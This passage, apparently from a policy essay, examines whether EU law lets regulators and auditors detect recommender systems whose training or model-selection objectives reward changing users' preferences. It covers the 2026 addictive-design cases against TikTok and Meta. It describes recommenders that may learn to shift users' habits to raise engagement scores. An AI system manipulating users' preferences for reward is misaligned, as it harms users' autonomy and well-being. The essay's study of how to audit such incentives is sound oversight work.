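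The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, they must assess the "systemic risks" from the design or use of their services, including their recommenders. These risks include harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. The companies must take reasonable measures to reduce these risks, such as testing and adapting their algorithms.

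Preference change is not on the list, so a platform has to consider it only where it contributes to one of the listed risks. A risk assessment should clearly cover a recommender that encouraged self-harm, but it might never mention one that gave adults a lasting taste for thrillers. This is a sensible way to set regulatory priorities, but it does not establish in general whether a system has an incentive to change its users' preferences.

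The Act also requires an annual independent audit at the company's expense. Auditors must have access to all relevant data and premises, and they give an opinion on whether the company has met its obligations. None of those obligations requires a company to calculate how much its recommender would gain by changing preferences, so an auditor could properly approve a risk assessment that never mentions this incentive. Companies must publish the audit reports but may remove confidential information, so a public report need not reveal a training objective even if the auditor examined it.

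The European Commission and the responsible national authority can require a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender. Vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. The Commission's detailed rules for these requests, which took effect in October 2025, give examples of such data, including individual users' histories of what they saw and did, and the results of A/B tests. Everyone else has less access, but platforms must describe the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, and the largest must offer a version that does not use profiling.

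Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The distortion can be either the system's objective or its effect, so a regulator need not prove that the company intended it.

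Each condition of the ban still leaves some preference shifts outside its scope. A recommender that openly shows more gaming videos until a user prefers them might use no prohibited technique and cause no significant harm. A regulator also needs a baseline to show that someone would otherwise have decided differently. Because the ban concerns a system's conduct and effects, a company can comply with it while training the system on an objective that rewards changing users' preferences.

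### The addictive-design cases

The European Commission has begun to use the Digital Services Act against features that encourage compulsive use. In *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, Isola (2026) notes that "addictive design" still has no precise definition. She argues that the term should cover a whole service whose interface, data and algorithms work together to maximise engagement. One example is an endless feed in which users never know when the next rewarding item will appear.

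On 6 February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the Act. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission was concerned that a constant supply of new videos could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them. Isola reports that later that month the Commission opened formal proceedings against the online shop Shein over features such as points that reward activity.

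In July, the Commission found that Meta had done too little to reduce the risks to users' mental health, and criticised infinite scrolling and videos that play automatically, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Brussels Moves to Force Meta and TikTok to Redesign 'Addictive' Apps* described the findings against Meta and TikTok as preliminary and both investigations as continuing. Meta disagreed with the findings and said they did not properly reflect its protections for teenagers. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

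On 6 November 2026 the EU told TikTok to change its For You feed, the app's main stream of recommended videos. *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (Euronews, 2026) reports the EU's view that the recommendation algorithm risks exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate".

These cases show that a regulator can challenge a company's account of its own risks. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports that in February the Commission faulted TikTok's risk assessment for not adequately addressing harm to users' health. The Commission also asked TikTok to disable infinite scrolling over time, introduce effective screen breaks and adapt its recommender.

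The published concerns are about design and its effects, not about what training rewards. According to IBTimes UK, the signs of compulsive use that TikTok allegedly disregarded include how long children use the app at night. Such figures can reveal a problem, but they don't show whether training rewards the recommender for making use compulsive. The proposed remedies might not remove such an incentive. If TikTok added screen breaks but still trained its recommender to maximise viewing over several months, any reward for strengthening users' habits might shrink but could remain.

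### What an auditor of incentives would need

To assess whether a system has an incentive to change its users' preferences, an auditor would need information about training and selection, and evidence about how users respond. The table compares these needs with what the Digital Services Act provides for the largest platforms.

| Need | What it would reveal | Provision in current EU law |
|---|---|---|
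| Training objective and time horizon | Whether training rewards later behaviour | Mostly: regulators can demand explanations and auditors can demand relevant data, but the public sees only the main parameters |
| Rules for selecting models | Whether an outer loop rewards changes in users | Mostly: regulators and auditors have the same powers, and vetted researchers can request A/B test results |
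| Logs of the lists shown and the choices made | How behaviour varies with what people see | Partly: vetted researchers can apply if they study a systemic risk |
| The right to run trials | Whether the recommender causes a shift, and whether the shift raises the score | No general right for outsiders |
| Repeated surveys of users | Whether preferences changed and users approve | No duty on platforms, though outsiders can survey volunteers |

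The auditor needs both the training objective and the rules for selecting models, because an outer loop that selects models can reward changes in users even if the training objective counts only the next click.

Logs must include what the platform offered as well as what users chose. Someone who picks a cooking video from a list of ten cooking videos has revealed little about whether they like cooking. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 method for estimating how preferences would have developed under another recommender also relies on these lists. Ideally, the logs would begin on a user's first day, because the platform may already have changed the user's preferences by any later date.

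The most serious gap is the lack of a right to run trials. With the code and logs, an auditor could establish that training *could* reward a change in preferences, but would still have to estimate how real users respond. The requirement that platforms offer a feed without profiling helps a little, because researchers could randomise volunteers between that feed and the personalised one, as in the study of X. But this would measure the effect of personalisation, and the two feeds might differ in many ways besides their objectives.

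Surveys are easier to arrange, but outsiders would have to recruit people willing to share their data. Heavy users and people who distrust researchers may refuse. A platform could invite a random sample of all its users, although some would refuse too.

### Objections from the platforms' side

Privacy is the strongest ground for refusing access. A list of what someone watched can reveal their religion, health or sexuality, and removing names may not protect them. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov identified people in a supposedly anonymous set of Netflix ratings by matching it with ratings posted elsewhere. Researchers therefore should not receive copies of raw logs if they can work inside a secure system that releases only aggregate results. But privacy does not justify withholding the objective, the time horizon or the selection rules, because these contain no information about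 individual users.

Platforms also have trade secrets to protect, since rivals could copy a successful objective and spammers could exploit it. The Digital Services Act allows a platform to seek changes to a researcher's request for access if granting it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. An auditor bound to secrecy can still examine the details and publish a narrower conclusion, such as whether any stage of training or selection counts results more than a day ahead. YouTube engineers have published a description of their automated outer loop, which suggests that companies can disclose a good deal about such systems without revealing their exact settings.

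The platform pays its auditor, and secrecy makes it harder for others to check the auditor's work. The Act limits how long the same auditor can serve and prohibits fees that depend on the result, but an auditor may still want to be hired again the next year. Rystrøm sees the same dilemma when companies audit themselves, because they have the best data but may not report unwelcome findings accurately. Regulators could reduce the problem by occasionally having a second team repeat an audit.

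Long trials can be expensive, especially if one group receives a recommender that earns less, but large platforms already run A/B tests, and the extra measurements need not involve many users. If 10,000 people in each of two groups answered a survey, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.04 standard deviations, a third of the shift in political opinion that the study of X found after people switched the algorithm on. Detecting a shift of 0.01 standard deviations with the same reliability would take 16 times as many people, about 160,000 per group, which is still less than 1% of the users of any platform large enough to fall under the Act's strictest duties.
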